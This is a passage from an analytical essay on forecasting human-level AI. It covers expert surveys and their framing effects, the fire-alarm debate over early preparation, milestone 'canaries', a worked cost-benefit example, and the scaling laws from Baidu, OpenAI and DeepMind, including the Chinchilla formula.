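The sequence of questions may have made the final dates later. Someone who has just allowed 50 years for AI researchers, and then has to think of a still harder job, will probably name a later date for it. Even within the sequence, the answers are inconsistent. FAOL cannot come before the last job is automated, yet its median date is ten years earlier than that job's. The people asked directly about HLMI also expected machines to do every task, including AI research, ten years before the other group expected machines to do AI research alone.

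These inconsistencies suggest that many respondents had no settled date in mind and produced one when they read the question. Other details of the survey make this likely. The invitation asked for "current best guesses" and estimated that the whole questionnaire would take 12 minutes. A third of respondents said they had thought only a little, or very little, about when something like HLMI would arrive. More than half believed they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher on the date, although the forecasts varied enormously. Respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 30 years, while for those who had been undergraduates in North America the figure was 74 years. Adamczewski remarks that a purist might call expert opinion on the question undefined or unstable.

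The agreement between the 2016 and 2019 surveys is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they asked about different milestones. Machines could meet the 2019 definition while failing at nearly a tenth of tasks, and they only had to beat the median paid worker. Respondents should have expected that milestone sooner, yet the median year was 2060, compared with 2058 for the stricter 2016 milestone. Either researchers had become more pessimistic, for which the recontacted group's answers are slight evidence, or they paid little attention to the definition.

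Researchers did change their forecasts for narrower achievements. The 2019 respondents expected AI to write a *New York Times* bestseller by 2034, 25 years earlier than the 2016 respondents had, and gave earlier dates for 13 of the 18 milestones that appeared in both surveys. Few of these changes were statistically significant on their own. Still, if researchers had derived the HLMI date from the steps leading to it, that date would probably have moved too.

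The surveys still show broad attitudes. Few respondents thought human-level AI impossible, and the typical one did not expect it within a decade. But a change of wording can shift the forecast date by 77 years, so a ten-year difference between two surveys means little.

### Who answered, and whether researchers can forecast

People who find the question misguided may refuse to answer it, which would make human-level AI look nearer in a survey than the profession thinks it is. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a lifelong critic of AI, told Müller and Bostrom that he "wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire". To check for this bias, they pressed 28 people who had not replied, 11 from the philosophy conference and 17 from the Top 100, and three then answered. The two from the Top 100 expected HLMI earlier than their group's median, and the one from the philosophy conference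 expected it later. Müller and Bostrom found no sign that non-respondents expected later dates, but they acknowledged that the sample was too small to be confident.

The choice of groups is a more definite problem. Two of them came from conferences that Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted, and one of these was the AGI group, which was probably biased towards early dates. The Top 100 figure avoids this problem but relies on only 29 people.

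The 2016 team designed its survey to reduce such bias. It invited every author it could contact from two large conferences. The invitation did not mention the subject, so people could not have decided whether to open the questionnaire based on their views about human-level AI. The team then compared public information about its respondents with information about 399 people who had not replied. The non-respondents had more citations on average (4,528 against 2,741) and had started their doctorates earlier. But neither characteristic predicted a person's HLMI date, so these differences probably had little effect on the results. Where people had studied did predict their date, but the two groups were similar in this respect. Grace and colleagues concede that respondents could still differ in ways they did not measure.

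The 2019 survey is harder to defend. Its 20% response rate includes many people who skipped the forecasting questions, and only about 11% of those contacted gave a usable HLMI forecast. Of the people who replied when the team contacted them a second time, 14% had studied in Asia, against 29% of those who did not reply. This may have made the group's dates later than the profession's, but it cannot explain the move from 2062 to 2076, because the same 49 people gave both answers.

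Critics could also say that machine-learning researchers do not represent AI as a whole. Grace and colleagues replied by citing a 2017 survey in which the computer scientist Toby Walsh asked a wider range of specialists almost the same question. His medians were 2061 for AI experts and 2065 for roboticists, close to the 2057 from the comparable question in 2016. This answers that narrow objection well, but it does not show that the date is right, because Walsh's respondents probably found the question as hard as everyone else did.

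The objection that bears most on accuracy is that knowing how to build AI is different from knowing when it will succeed. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found in a long study that political experts forecast worse than crude statistical extrapolation. Grace and colleagues raised this study themselves and gave three replies:

- **Regular progress.** Individual breakthroughs are unpredictable, but many technologies have improved at a steady rate over the long run, and researchers could use such trends.
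- **Pooling.** An average of many forecasts often beats a typical individual's.
- **Checkable milestones.** The survey also asked about achievements due within ten years, which would show how reliable the respondents were.

The first reply describes what researchers could do, but the framing effects suggest that most did not do it. Pooling cancels errors that point in different directions but leaves any error that the respondents share. The third reply is the most promising, but Zhang and colleagues found no significant correlation between a person's dates for the milestones and their date for HLMI. A good record on the milestones may therefore reveal little about the long-range forecast.

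None of the teams claimed to have found the true date. Müller and Bostrom wanted to "gauge the perception". In their report on the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues call researchers' predictions one piece of evidence among others, and not a reliable guide to the truth.

### How "around 2050" became the accepted figure

A date near 2050 was already familiar when the 2016 survey appeared. AI Impacts lists the surveys from 2009 to 2013 that asked for probabilities, and all their medians fall between 2035 and 2050. Müller and Bostrom summarised their results as 2040 to 2050, and Bostrom used them in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The Top 100 result was especially easy to quote because it came from the field's most cited authors and was a round number.

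The 2016 and 2019 surveys gave dates about ten years later than Müller and Bostrom's, and all three surveys used different definitions. For most purposes, 2060 was close enough to 2050 to count as agreement, and the 2023 survey's date of 2047 was again near mid-century.

Writers also tended to leave out the later date, for FAOL. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cite the 2023 survey and found seven that reported a forecast for HLMI or FAOL. Six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both. For the 2016 survey, giving only the HLMI date means reporting 2061 and omitting 2138. One could prefer the HLMI question because it is more direct and does not follow a list of hard jobs, but the surveys do not show that it produces the better forecast.

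The single year also doesn't show how wide the forecasts were, so Adamczewski recommends always reporting at least two points on the curve. The researchers whose answers produced "around 2050" also gave human-level AI about a 10% chance of arriving within roughly 10 to 16 years. The years for that 10% chance were 2022 and 2024 in Müller and Bostrom's poll, 2025 or 2032 in the 2016 survey, depending on the method, and 2034 in the 2019 survey. A government that took these forecasts seriously would have needed a plan for an arrival that early as well as for one around 2050.

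## 2014 to 2021: the argument that no one has a plan for an early arrival

In May 2014 three physicists and a computer scientist complained in The Independent, a British newspaper, that hardly anyone was preparing for AI that could outthink people. In *Transcendence Looks at the Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Hawking, Russell and colleagues (2014) imagined a superior alien civilisation sending word that it would arrive in a few decades. They wrote that nobody would reply "call us when you get here", but that people were more or less doing this with AI. They knew of little serious research on the subject outside four small non-profit institutes. Stuart Russell, the computer scientist, gave a sharper version of the story in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. As TIME's *Stuart Russell* retells it, the aliens email to say they will arrive in 30 to 50 years, and humanity sends an automatic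 out-of-office reply.

The comparison shows that a distant date is no excuse for doing nothing. But the aliens have announced that they are coming in a message everyone can read, while AI researchers had only estimates, which varied with the wording of the question. Some distinguished researchers thought human-level AI was impossible. People are also building AI themselves and could slow down, but they could not slow an alien fleet. A closer comparison would be a faint signal that some astronomers think is a message and others think is noise.

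Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, was one of the few writers of the time to use the words "contingency plan". His *Technology roulette* (2018) lists contingency planning, careful design and international cooperation as ways for the US military to limit the risk of losing control of complex technologies such as AI. The entrepreneur Piers Linney has since called on governments to prepare "trigger points" and "contingency playbooks" for superintelligence. An essay about fire alarms made the fullest case that waiting is a mistake.

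### What a fire alarm does

In October 2017, MIRI announced *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher there. The essay addressed people who said AGI was too far off for anyone to do useful work on its dangers. Yudkowsky argued that they were, in effect, waiting for some later event to make it clear to everyone that it was time to start. Someone who had really planned to wait would have a schedule showing what to begin and how long before AGI arrived. He thought most had no schedule and were simply procrastinating.

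His first premise is about how people react to danger when others are present. In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Students on their own reported the smoke 75% of the time. If students in groups of three had acted independently at that rate, at least one would have reported it 98% of the time. Someone reported it in only three of eight groups, so the presence of others held the students back. A student sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke reported it 10% of the time.

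Yudkowsky's explanation is that nobody wants to look frightened, so each person acts calm while checking on the others, who are acting calm too. A fire alarm creates common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows there is a reason to leave and knows that everyone else knows it. People can then leave without embarrassment, even though an alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door.

The experiment is good evidence that groups can be slow to react, but it does not establish that embarrassment is the reason. Grace (2021) points out in *Beyond fire alarms* that the students who stayed said they had decided the smoke was not from a fire. Many took it for steam or air-conditioning vapour, and two suggested it was a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly. They may have misjudged their own motives, but they may also have treated their neighbours' calm as evidence that there was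 no fire, which is often sensible.

### Experts who thought the breakthrough was far away

The second premise is that even the people closest to a breakthrough often think it is decades away shortly before it happens. Yudkowsky's main cases are these:

| Who | What he said | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Wilbur Wright, 1901 | Powered flight was fifty years away | He and his brother flew in 1903 |
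| Ernest Rutherford, 1933 | Useful energy from splitting atoms was "moonshine" | The first reactor ran in 1942 |
| Enrico Fermi, 1939 | He was 90% sure that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction | He oversaw that reactor |

People further from the work know even less. Yudkowsky argued that a breakthrough comes when the best-informed team is ready, so what the average expert knows is poor evidence about when it will come. Researchers also judge how far off human-level AI is by how hard their work feels, although their tools keep improving. He asked on Twitter how many years back one would have to go for a single graduate to be able to do in a week anything the whole field could do with neural networks at that time. The most common answer was five.

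In each of these cases the breakthrough did come soon, so they cannot show how often that happens. Yudkowsky concedes that people also said "fifty years" when it really was fifty years away. Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky made the opposite mistake about AI, predicting it too early. The Wright quotation is also doubtful evidence. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a later restatement of the argument, calls it a "dejected" remark and gives the figure as a thousand years.

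The experts may have reasoned soundly. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay compared the problem to rolling a twenty-sided die until it shows a 1. The expected wait is twenty rolls, and it is still twenty just before the 1 comes up. If AGI has the same chance of arriving every year, a good forecaster will give the same median wait until it arrives. Fermi's 90% confidence also left a 10% chance that he was wrong. The cases therefore show only that a late median does not rule out an early arrival.

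The claim about the best-informed team is strongest when the team works in secret, as the builders of the atomic bomb did. Another reader objected that an outsider who sees no sign of AGI in published work has at least weak evidence that it is not close. AI companies publish and sell much of what they make, so outsiders can see more of their work than outsiders could see of the bomb project in 1944, though a company may be well ahead of its latest product.

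Yudkowsky also doubted that confident claims that AGI was far off were based on any model of progress. At a conference where famous researchers had agreed that it was very far off, he asked them to name the least impressive feat they were very confident AI could not manage within two years. After a silence, two people answered. One named a robot putting away dishes without breaking any. The other named a score of 80% to 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences in which it takes common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. The best score was then between 50% and 60%, and a few months later a new method reached about 70%.

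The exchange shows how little the panel had thought about near-term limits, but one conference is a small sample. The Winograd prediction also seems to have been narrowly right, since language models did not pass 80% until 2019. And a person can be unsure which particular feats AI will achieve soon and still have reasons to think that human-level AI is far away.

### Why Yudkowsky expected no agreed sign

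Yudkowsky concluded that no development short of AGI itself will convince everyone that AGI is close. He expected signs, but thought people would always be able to dispute them. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, researchers learned mostly that narrow methods could play chess well. He thought that AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat leading players at the board game Go, used more general methods, so researchers learned more about progress from it. But nobody knew whether such a win came ten years before AGI or fifty, and sceptics could say that Go had turned out to be easy too.

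He added that leading scientists had in effect published their own criteria for an alarm, and that all of them would be met too late. The scientists would believe AGI was near when they could see how to build it, when their work stopped feeling difficult, or when their systems seemed as clever as people in conversation. He also expected institutions that ignored the prospect of AGI in thirty years to respond badly to uncertain evidence that it was five years away.

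So far he has been right that no sign would settle the matter. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?*, an explainer on his essay, notes that AI has passed many proposed markers, including chess, Go and the Turing test, without most people concluding that AGI was imminent. It gives a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad as an example of a possible alarm. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025, and experts' predicted dates for AGI still differ by decades.

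He also predicted that people would stay about equally uncertain until very near the end, which has held up less well. According to *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, the Metaculus community's predicted date for general AI was 2049 in 2021, but it moved to 2037 in 2022 and to 2033 in 2023. Those forecasters responded to evidence that others continued to dispute, and an official could do the same.

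### Grace's reply: people build fire alarms

Katja Grace of AI Impacts accepted about half of Yudkowsky's essay. She agreed that fear of judgement probably makes people too cautious about voicing concern, but disputed that fire alarms solve the problem or that people need them.

Grace describes a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment in which an alarm was also ringing. The person who was alone got up, but the one sitting with actors stayed. In another filmed test, people who heard an alarm waited for instructions, then moved quickly when someone in a safety vest told them to leave. In 1979 a fire at a Woolworths shop in Manchester killed ten people, all in the restaurant, where some customers had reportedly wanted to finish their meals. Grace thinks real alarms work because they wake people, make an unbearable noise, carry the authority of whoever runs the building, and give cautious people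 a reason to leave besides their own fear.

She then looks at other dangers. In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences reported strong evidence that certain chemicals were depleting the ozone layer, and several countries banned them. A few biologists worried about experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and their concern led to the Asilomar conference on the risks. In both cases, she finds that a few people spoke up early, others checked, and concern spread without any single moment that persuaded everyone.

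That process works if it finishes before the harm is done. Grace herself suspects that people will act together too late on AI. Her examples are also dangers that people eventually addressed, so they may make the process look more reliable than it is.

Yudkowsky wants people to act without waiting for agreement, while Grace wants them to keep following the evidence and to correct for the social pressure against looking worried. She denies that the lack of an alarm is itself a reason to act immediately.

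Her most practical point is that people create fire alarms, decide how much smoke should set them off and tell everyone to leave when they ring. She proposes doing the same for AI by choosing measurable benchmarks early, measuring them carefully and publicly, and getting authorities to agree in advance on the precautions that follow. People don't look frightened when they write such a rule long before an emergency, or when they later follow it because it is required. This is very close to a contingency plan, and since 2023 some AI companies have adopted thresholds of this general kind. Her proposal also answers much of Yudkowsky's argument, because an authority can act on a benchmark even if half the profession thinks it proves nothing.

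### Choosing a warning sign from a map

Grace's proposal leaves open which benchmark to choose. Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, offered a method, named after the birds that miners once used to detect bad air. Their complaint about surveys was that a median year doesn't explain why experts disagree or what would change their minds. Their method has three steps:

1. **Collect milestones.** Ask experts what AI cannot yet do that it would need to do. The questions should fit each person's knowledge. A machine-learning researcher can describe the limits of the methods they use every day, and a psychologist can say which human abilities machines lack.
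2. **Map the dependencies.** Bring the experts together to draw arrows between milestones. An arrow from A to B means that progress on A would allow progress on B.
3. **Pick the canaries.** Look for a milestone with many outgoing arrows, since reaching it would unlock many others, or for a bottleneck, a milestone that is the only way to an important later one.

Cremer and Whittlestone tried this on HLMI, which they defined as performing like an average adult on the main cognitive abilities needed for economically relevant work. That is a weaker standard than the one in the Grace surveys. They drew the map themselves, starting from interviews in which 25 experts described what was holding machine learning back. In one part of the map, handling abstract concepts leads to accounting for things that cannot be observed, which leads to reasoning about causes.

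The map gave three candidate canaries:

- **Separable representations.** The system can break an input into distinct parts and track which part fills which role. Cremer and Whittlestone thought that grammar, mathematical reasoning, concept formation and flexible memory all depend on this.
- **Flexible memory.** The system can store knowledge, recognise when it applies and reuse it, which would help it go on learning from new data.
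- **Positing unobservables.** The system can use ideas that are not visible in a scene, such as a person's intentions.

The method makes experts state assumptions they would otherwise keep to themselves, so others can challenge a particular arrow. But two people drew this map, and they call it far from definitive. Because HLMI is so abstract, they expected more reliable results for narrower events, such as the use of chatbots to manipulate voters. They also warned that a good map of what AI lacks could help researchers build HLMI sooner.

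The candidate canaries are abilities with no agreed test, so officials could argue about whether a system had "flexible memory" much as they could argue about AGI. A canary is also useful only if it leaves enough time to act before the danger arrives, and Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledged that some milestones might lead to the next ones very quickly. They preferred to set a low bar for what counts as a canary and risk false alarms, because watching the wrong milestone usually does less harm than missing the right one. They wanted canaries to prompt public debate and closer monitoring, but did not specify who would have to act when a milestone was reached.

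### When preparing early pays

Whether a government should prepare before any sign of human-level AI appears depends partly on the expected costs and benefits. Suppose it gives human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving within ten years, roughly what the surveys implied, spread evenly at 1% a year. A plan costs $500 million, takes five years to build, and is useless until finished. If human-level AI arrived with no plan in place, it would do $1 trillion of damage, a little under 1% of the world's annual output. A finished plan would prevent half of that. All of these figures except the 10% are invented.

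An arrival has a 5% chance of happening in the first five years and a 5% chance in the second five. If the government starts now, the plan will be too late for the first period but ready for the second. The expected saving is 0.05 × 0.5 × $1 trillion, or $25 billion, which is fifty times the cost. If the government waits five years to start, the plan will be ready only as the decade ends and will save nothing within it.

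| Assumption changed | Chance that starting now makes the difference | Expected saving | Worth $500 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | $25 billion | Yes |
| Chance of arrival is 1%, not 10% | 0.5% | $2.5 billion | Yes |
| Plan takes nine years to build | 1% | $5 billion | Yes |
| Plan takes ten years to build | 0% | Nothing | No |
| 90% chance of an accepted sign five years ahead | 0.5% | $2.5 billion | Yes |
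| Damage is $10 billion | 5% | $250 million | No |
| Plan prevents 0.5% of the damage | 5% | $250 million | No |

The calculation leaves out interest, any use the plan might have after ten years, and any harm from the plan itself, such as badly chosen restrictions.

In the row about an accepted sign, the government could wait and lose nothing if a sign that everyone accepted were certain to come five years ahead. But waiting is the better choice here only if the government is more than 98% sure that such a sign will come. A modest doubt is therefore enough to justify preparing, even without Yudkowsky's stronger claim in the fire-alarm argument that no alarm will ever sound.

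Because the saving is found by multiplying the factors, any one of them could be fifty times smaller and the plan would still pay for itself. To reach that limit, the chance of arrival within a decade would have to fall to 0.2%, far below what the surveyed researchers gave, or the damage to $20 billion, which is possible if arrival is gradual and harmless. The most doubtful assumption is that the plan works. A plan written years ahead for a technology nobody has seen might well prevent less than 1% of the damage, and a larger chance of arrival would then increase the saving only in proportion.

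*In order to prepare for the impact of AI* (Baum 2018) compares the risk from AGI with the risk from large asteroids. The US Congress had NASA track these asteroids although the chance of a collision is about 1 in 5,000 per century. Seth Baum, a researcher on catastrophic risks, thought the chance of an AGI catastrophe over the next century could be 1 in 100 or even 1 in 10, which is 50 to 500 times higher. Astronomers can calculate orbits, whereas Baum's figures are judgements based on the pace of research and the concern among experts. Astronomers also know what to look for, so money spent on tracking asteroids reliably buys information, but it is not clear that money spent on preparing for AGI would do the same.

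### The objections of the time

Many people already doubted that plans would work. A plan may contain nothing useful if nobody can describe the event it is for. Baum reports that the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden and the computer scientist Oren Etzioni thought human-level AI was possible in the distant future, but that it was far too early to worry about it.

Yudkowsky replied that researchers had already published lists of technical safety problems to work on. He suggested that anyone who still preferred to wait should spend a couple of hours every six months devising the best scheme they could for making AGI safe, and publish it even if it was bad. This is a reasonable answer for research, where an early failure can teach something, but a weaker one for government, where a bad scheme can become law. Officials can still settle the parts of a plan that do not depend on what AGI turns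 out to be like, such as who will assess a laboratory's claim, who can demand access to its systems and which foreign governments to call, though they cannot sensibly decide in advance exactly which uses to restrict.

Some of this work is slow, which is a reason to start before the details are clear. Imagining the Digital Future's *Work must begin today on forging international agreements* (2026) argues for starting now on global rules for AGI because they will be so hard to agree on. The table shows a limit to this argument. If the rules would take longer than the time available, starting now does not help with an early arrival, and a smaller plan that a government can finish in time is more useful.

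Etzioni later argued that people could watch for canaries instead of worrying now. The Effective Altruism Forum post *New article from Oren Etzioni* collects replies, one of which is that his position relies on ample time between the canaries' collapse and AGI, and that without that time people should worry much sooner. Cremer and Whittlestone had to assume the same gap, which nobody had measured.

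Other critics said that attention is limited and that AI's present harms should come first. Yudkowsky said that people who changed the subject from human extinction to the security of self-driving cars were derailing the conversation. His complaint does not help someone who has to divide a fixed budget between a harm that is already happening and one with a 10% chance of arising. Cremer and Whittlestone accepted that attention and money are scarce, and proposed using canaries to decide where to spend them.

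Baum argued that the two causes could share institutions, citing a new group in the US Congress that dealt with existing AI. More recently, RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* asked which "no regret" investments would benefit society even if a new risk never appeared. A public body with the staff to test AI systems is a good candidate, since it could look for biased lending decisions now and for a warning sign later. A treaty on AGI would do much less for people already harmed by AI, so its supporters have to justify it by the chance of an early arrival alone.

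## 2017 to 2022: scaling laws and the claim that scale is enough

The expert surveys did not rule out an early arrival of human-level AI, but they did not show how it could happen. Between 2017 and 2022, researchers at Baidu, OpenAI and DeepMind found that a neural network's errors fall along a smooth curve as its developers add data, parameters and compute, so they can use small experiments to predict the results of large ones. Some people concluded that continuing to scale up in this way would lead to human-level AI.

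The measurements are strong evidence that larger networks make better predictions, but much weaker evidence that scale is enough for human-level AI, because nobody had shown how good a network's predictions must be before it can do everything a person can.

### The first scaling curves

*Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) reported the first broad test, run at the Chinese company Baidu. The researchers took leading networks for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition, and trained versions of each on portions of its data that roughly doubled in size each time. At each step they searched for the network that made the fewest errors on unseen examples. The experiments used about 50 years of processor time.

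In all four areas the error followed a power law, so each doubling of the data cut it by the same percentage, which depends on the exponent. For translation the exponent was −0.128, so doubling the data cut the error by about 8.5%, and halving the error would take about 225 times as much data. Theorists had predicted exponents of −0.5 or −1, which would mean that halving the error took only four times or twice as much data. Hestness and colleagues measured exponents from −0.35 to −0.07, and at −0.07 halving the error takes about 20,000 times as much data.

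Better network designs lowered the whole curve without making it steeper. Hestness and colleagues also expected every curve to flatten eventually, since some errors are unavoidable.

The Baidu researchers recommended scaling partly because it was less risky than looking for better designs, which often depends on "unreliable epiphany". Armstrong and Sotala drew a similar distinction between insight and grind. If the curves hold, a company can buy some of its progress. But *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) pointed out that the Baidu work gave no way to predict how well a network of a particular size would do.

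### The Bitter Lesson

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argues from history instead of measurement. Richard Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward. From 70 years of AI research, he concluded that general methods which exploit computation work best in the end, "and by a large margin". In his account, researchers like to build their own knowledge of a subject into a program. This helps at first, but progress stalls, and a simpler method does better as computing gets cheaper.

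He gave four cases. The program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game. Go programs succeeded the same way twenty years later, with the addition of learning from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract. In vision, networks that learn their own features replaced hand-designed ones.

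People often cite Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" in support of the scaling hypothesis, but it supports a weaker claim. Sutton compared methods that can use more computation with methods that cannot, which does not show that any method available in 2019 would reach human level if someone made it large enough. Self-play and the networks used in vision had to be discovered before anyone could scale them. All of his cases are successes, and he did not look for areas where extra computation achieved little. He ended by asking for AI that makes its own discoveries, as people do, instead of having human discoveries built in, and a network trained on human writing fits that description only partly.

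### Kaplan's laws and the advice to build bigger

Ten months later, a team mostly from OpenAI measured what Hestness and colleagues had left open. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained language models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on up to 23 billion tokens of text. A token is a word or part of a word, about four characters on average. The models were transformers, the network design behind most large language models.

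They measured error by the loss. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that came next, averaged over the text. A model that always gives the right token a 50% chance has a loss of 0.69, and one that always gives it 10% has a loss of 2.30. A loss of zero would require predicting every token with certainty, which is impossible because writers have real choices about what to write next.

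The loss fell as a power of model size, data and compute, as long as the other two factors were not limiting it. Doubling the parameters cut the loss by about 5%, and using ten times the compute efficiently cut it by about 11%. The network's shape hardly mattered. Kaplan and colleagues found that changing the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 affected the loss only slightly.

A developer with a fixed budget then has to choose between a larger model and more text. The link between the two is a simple rule:

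**C ≈ 6ND**

C is the number of operations in training, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. To process one token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more per parameter, so C ≈ 6ND. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹), or 3.15 × 10²³ operations.

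Kaplan and colleagues advised spending most of any increase in compute on model size, writing that "big models may be more important than big data". With ten times the compute, a developer should make the model about 5.5 times larger and use only about 1.8 times as much text. They favored size even though, in their own results, extra data reduced the loss slightly faster than extra parameters did. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, explains that a larger model needs fewer tokens to reach a given loss.

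"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" also pointed out that its laws could not all hold indefinitely. If data grew as slowly as the paper recommended, the loss predicted from compute would eventually fall below the lowest loss possible with that amount of data. The paper estimated that this would happen at around 9 × 10²³ operations, give or take a factor of ten. That estimate is only about three times the compute that OpenAI used for GPT-3 a few months later.

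### GPT-3 as evidence

GPT-3 was a test of whether the curve would continue. It had over 100 times as many parameters as its predecessor, GPT-2, and much the same design. Brown, Mann and colleagues trained eight versions, the smallest with 125 million parameters. They reported in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) that the loss stayed close to the power law across another hundredfold increase in compute.

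The surprise was what the largest model could do. Until then, developers who wanted a language model to perform a task usually had to train it further on thousands of examples. GPT-3 could often manage with a few examples, or just an instruction, in the text it received, and none of its parameters changed. Arithmetic shows the effect most clearly:

| Task, with a few examples given | 13 billion parameters | 175 billion parameters |
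|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | About 50% correct | 100% |
| Three-digit addition | Under 10% | 80% |
| Three-digit subtraction | Under 10% | 94% |
| Four-digit addition | Under 10% | 26% |

To check whether the largest GPT-3 model had memorised the answers, Brown and colleagues searched the training text for their 2,000 three-digit addition problems and found 17. The model also made mistakes such as failing to carry a 1, which suggests that it was calculating. But the search covered only two ways of writing each problem. Accuracy also fell quickly with longer numbers, so the model had not learned a general method of addition.

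GPT-3's other results were uneven. It answered 65% of college-entrance analogy questions correctly, while applicants averaged 57%. People asked to tell its short news articles from real ones were right 52% of the time, barely better than guessing. But it could not spell a word backwards, and it was only beginning to do better than chance on a hard test of whether one sentence implies another.

*Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a report on a discussion of GPT-3, records that participants found it remarkable that the model's abilities came merely from more parameters and data. Several expected the trend to continue in much larger models. The evidence favours scale as the cause in this case, since the eight versions differed in little except size. But a particular skill can improve suddenly even while loss falls smoothly, as arithmetic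 did here, and nobody could have predicted that jump from the loss curve.

### Chinchilla and the formula for loss

In March 2022 a DeepMind team found that OpenAI's advice about model size was wrong. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models, with up to 16 billion parameters, and concluded in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that model size and the amount of training data should grow at the same rate. With ten times the compute, a developer should make both about 3.2 times larger.

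They gave two reasons for the difference. Developers gradually reduce how far each training step adjusts the parameters. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule of reductions for every run and taken readings partway through, which made shorter training look less effective than it was. Most of the Kaplan team's models were also much smaller, and the best balance between size and data shifts a little as models grow.

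One of the DeepMind team's three methods was to fit a formula to the final loss of every run:

**L(N, D) = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ**

| Symbol | Meaning | Published value |
|---|---|---|
| L | Predicted loss at the end of training | |
| N | Number of parameters | |
| D | Number of training tokens | |
| E | Loss that would remain with unlimited size and data | 1.69 |
| A | Scale of the penalty for limited size | 406.4 |
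| a | How fast that penalty shrinks as the model grows | 0.34 |
| B | Scale of the penalty for limited data | 410.7 |
| b | How fast that penalty shrinks as data grows | 0.28 |

To test their conclusion, Hoffmann and colleagues built Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. By the rule above, that takes about 5.9 × 10²³ operations. The formula gives:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28 ≈ 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

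With ten times the compute, shared equally, the model has 221 billion parameters and 4.4 trillion tokens:

L ≈ 1.69 + 0.056 + 0.118 ≈ 1.86

The loss falls by 0.07, or less than 4%. On average (a geometric mean), the model's probability for the correct next token rises from 14.4% to 15.5%. Each further tenfold increase buys less:

| Compute, relative to Chinchilla | Parameters | Tokens | Loss, published constants | Loss, corrected constants |
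|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.937 | 1.974 |
| 10 | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.865 | 1.921 |
| 100 | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.814 | 1.886 |
| 1,000 | 2.2 trillion | 44 trillion | 1.778 | 1.863 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | Unlimited | 1.690 | 1.817 |

The last column uses constants from *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024). Besiroglu and colleagues noticed that the published formula did not match the rest of the DeepMind paper. It implied that developers should use about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas the paper's other two methods implied about 20, which is also what Chinchilla used. The researchers did not have the original data, so they recovered the results of 240 runs from the positions and colours of the dots on a published chart.

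Their fit gave E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, a = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and b = 0.3658, and brought the best ratio back to about 20. The published values were inaccurate for two reasons. Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the penalty for limited data by about 13% at typical sizes. Their fitting program had also stopped too early, as they later confirmed. The corrected ratio supports Chinchilla's main conclusion, and the corrected fit lowers the gain from ten times the compute even further, to about 0.05.

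Much of the loss is unavoidable, so a fall of 3% or 4% can understate the benefit of scaling. Kaplan and colleagues had suggested that the distance from this floor is the more meaningful measure, and ten times the compute reduces that distance by about 30%. Small changes in loss can also accompany noticeable changes in ability. Chinchilla used about the same compute as an earlier DeepMind model, Gopher, which had four times as many parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. By the formula, Chinchilla's loss is just 0.03 to 0.06 lower, depending on the constants, yet it scored 67.6% on a broad set of exam questions, compared with Gopher's 60.0%. DeepMind had made some other changes, so the balance of size and data may not explain the whole difference. A panel of 73 forecasters had expected the best score in June 2023 to be 63.4%, and Chinchilla passed that fifteen months early.

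### What Chinchilla meant for the scaling claim

Chinchilla did better than Gopher with fewer parameters. After that, people could no longer reasonably claim that the number of parameters was what mattered. They could still claim that compute was what mattered, if it was divided sensibly between model size and training data.

The new advice made data a more serious constraint. Under Kaplan's advice, a developer could mostly keep buying more chips. Under Hoffmann's, a model the size of GPT-3 needed about 3.7 trillion tokens, twelve times what OpenAI had used, and one with ten trillion parameters would need over 200 trillion. Hoffmann and colleagues speculated that larger datasets would help only if their quality was high.

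Chinchilla is also evidence that ideas still mattered. According to the formula, dividing compute better between model size and training data helped as much as using two to three and a half times the compute at Gopher's proportions. This is easy to accept for someone who thinks scale is the main driver, but someone who thinks scale alone is enough has to count it as an incremental improvement. That seems fair here, since only the proportions changed.

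### From better prediction to general intelligence

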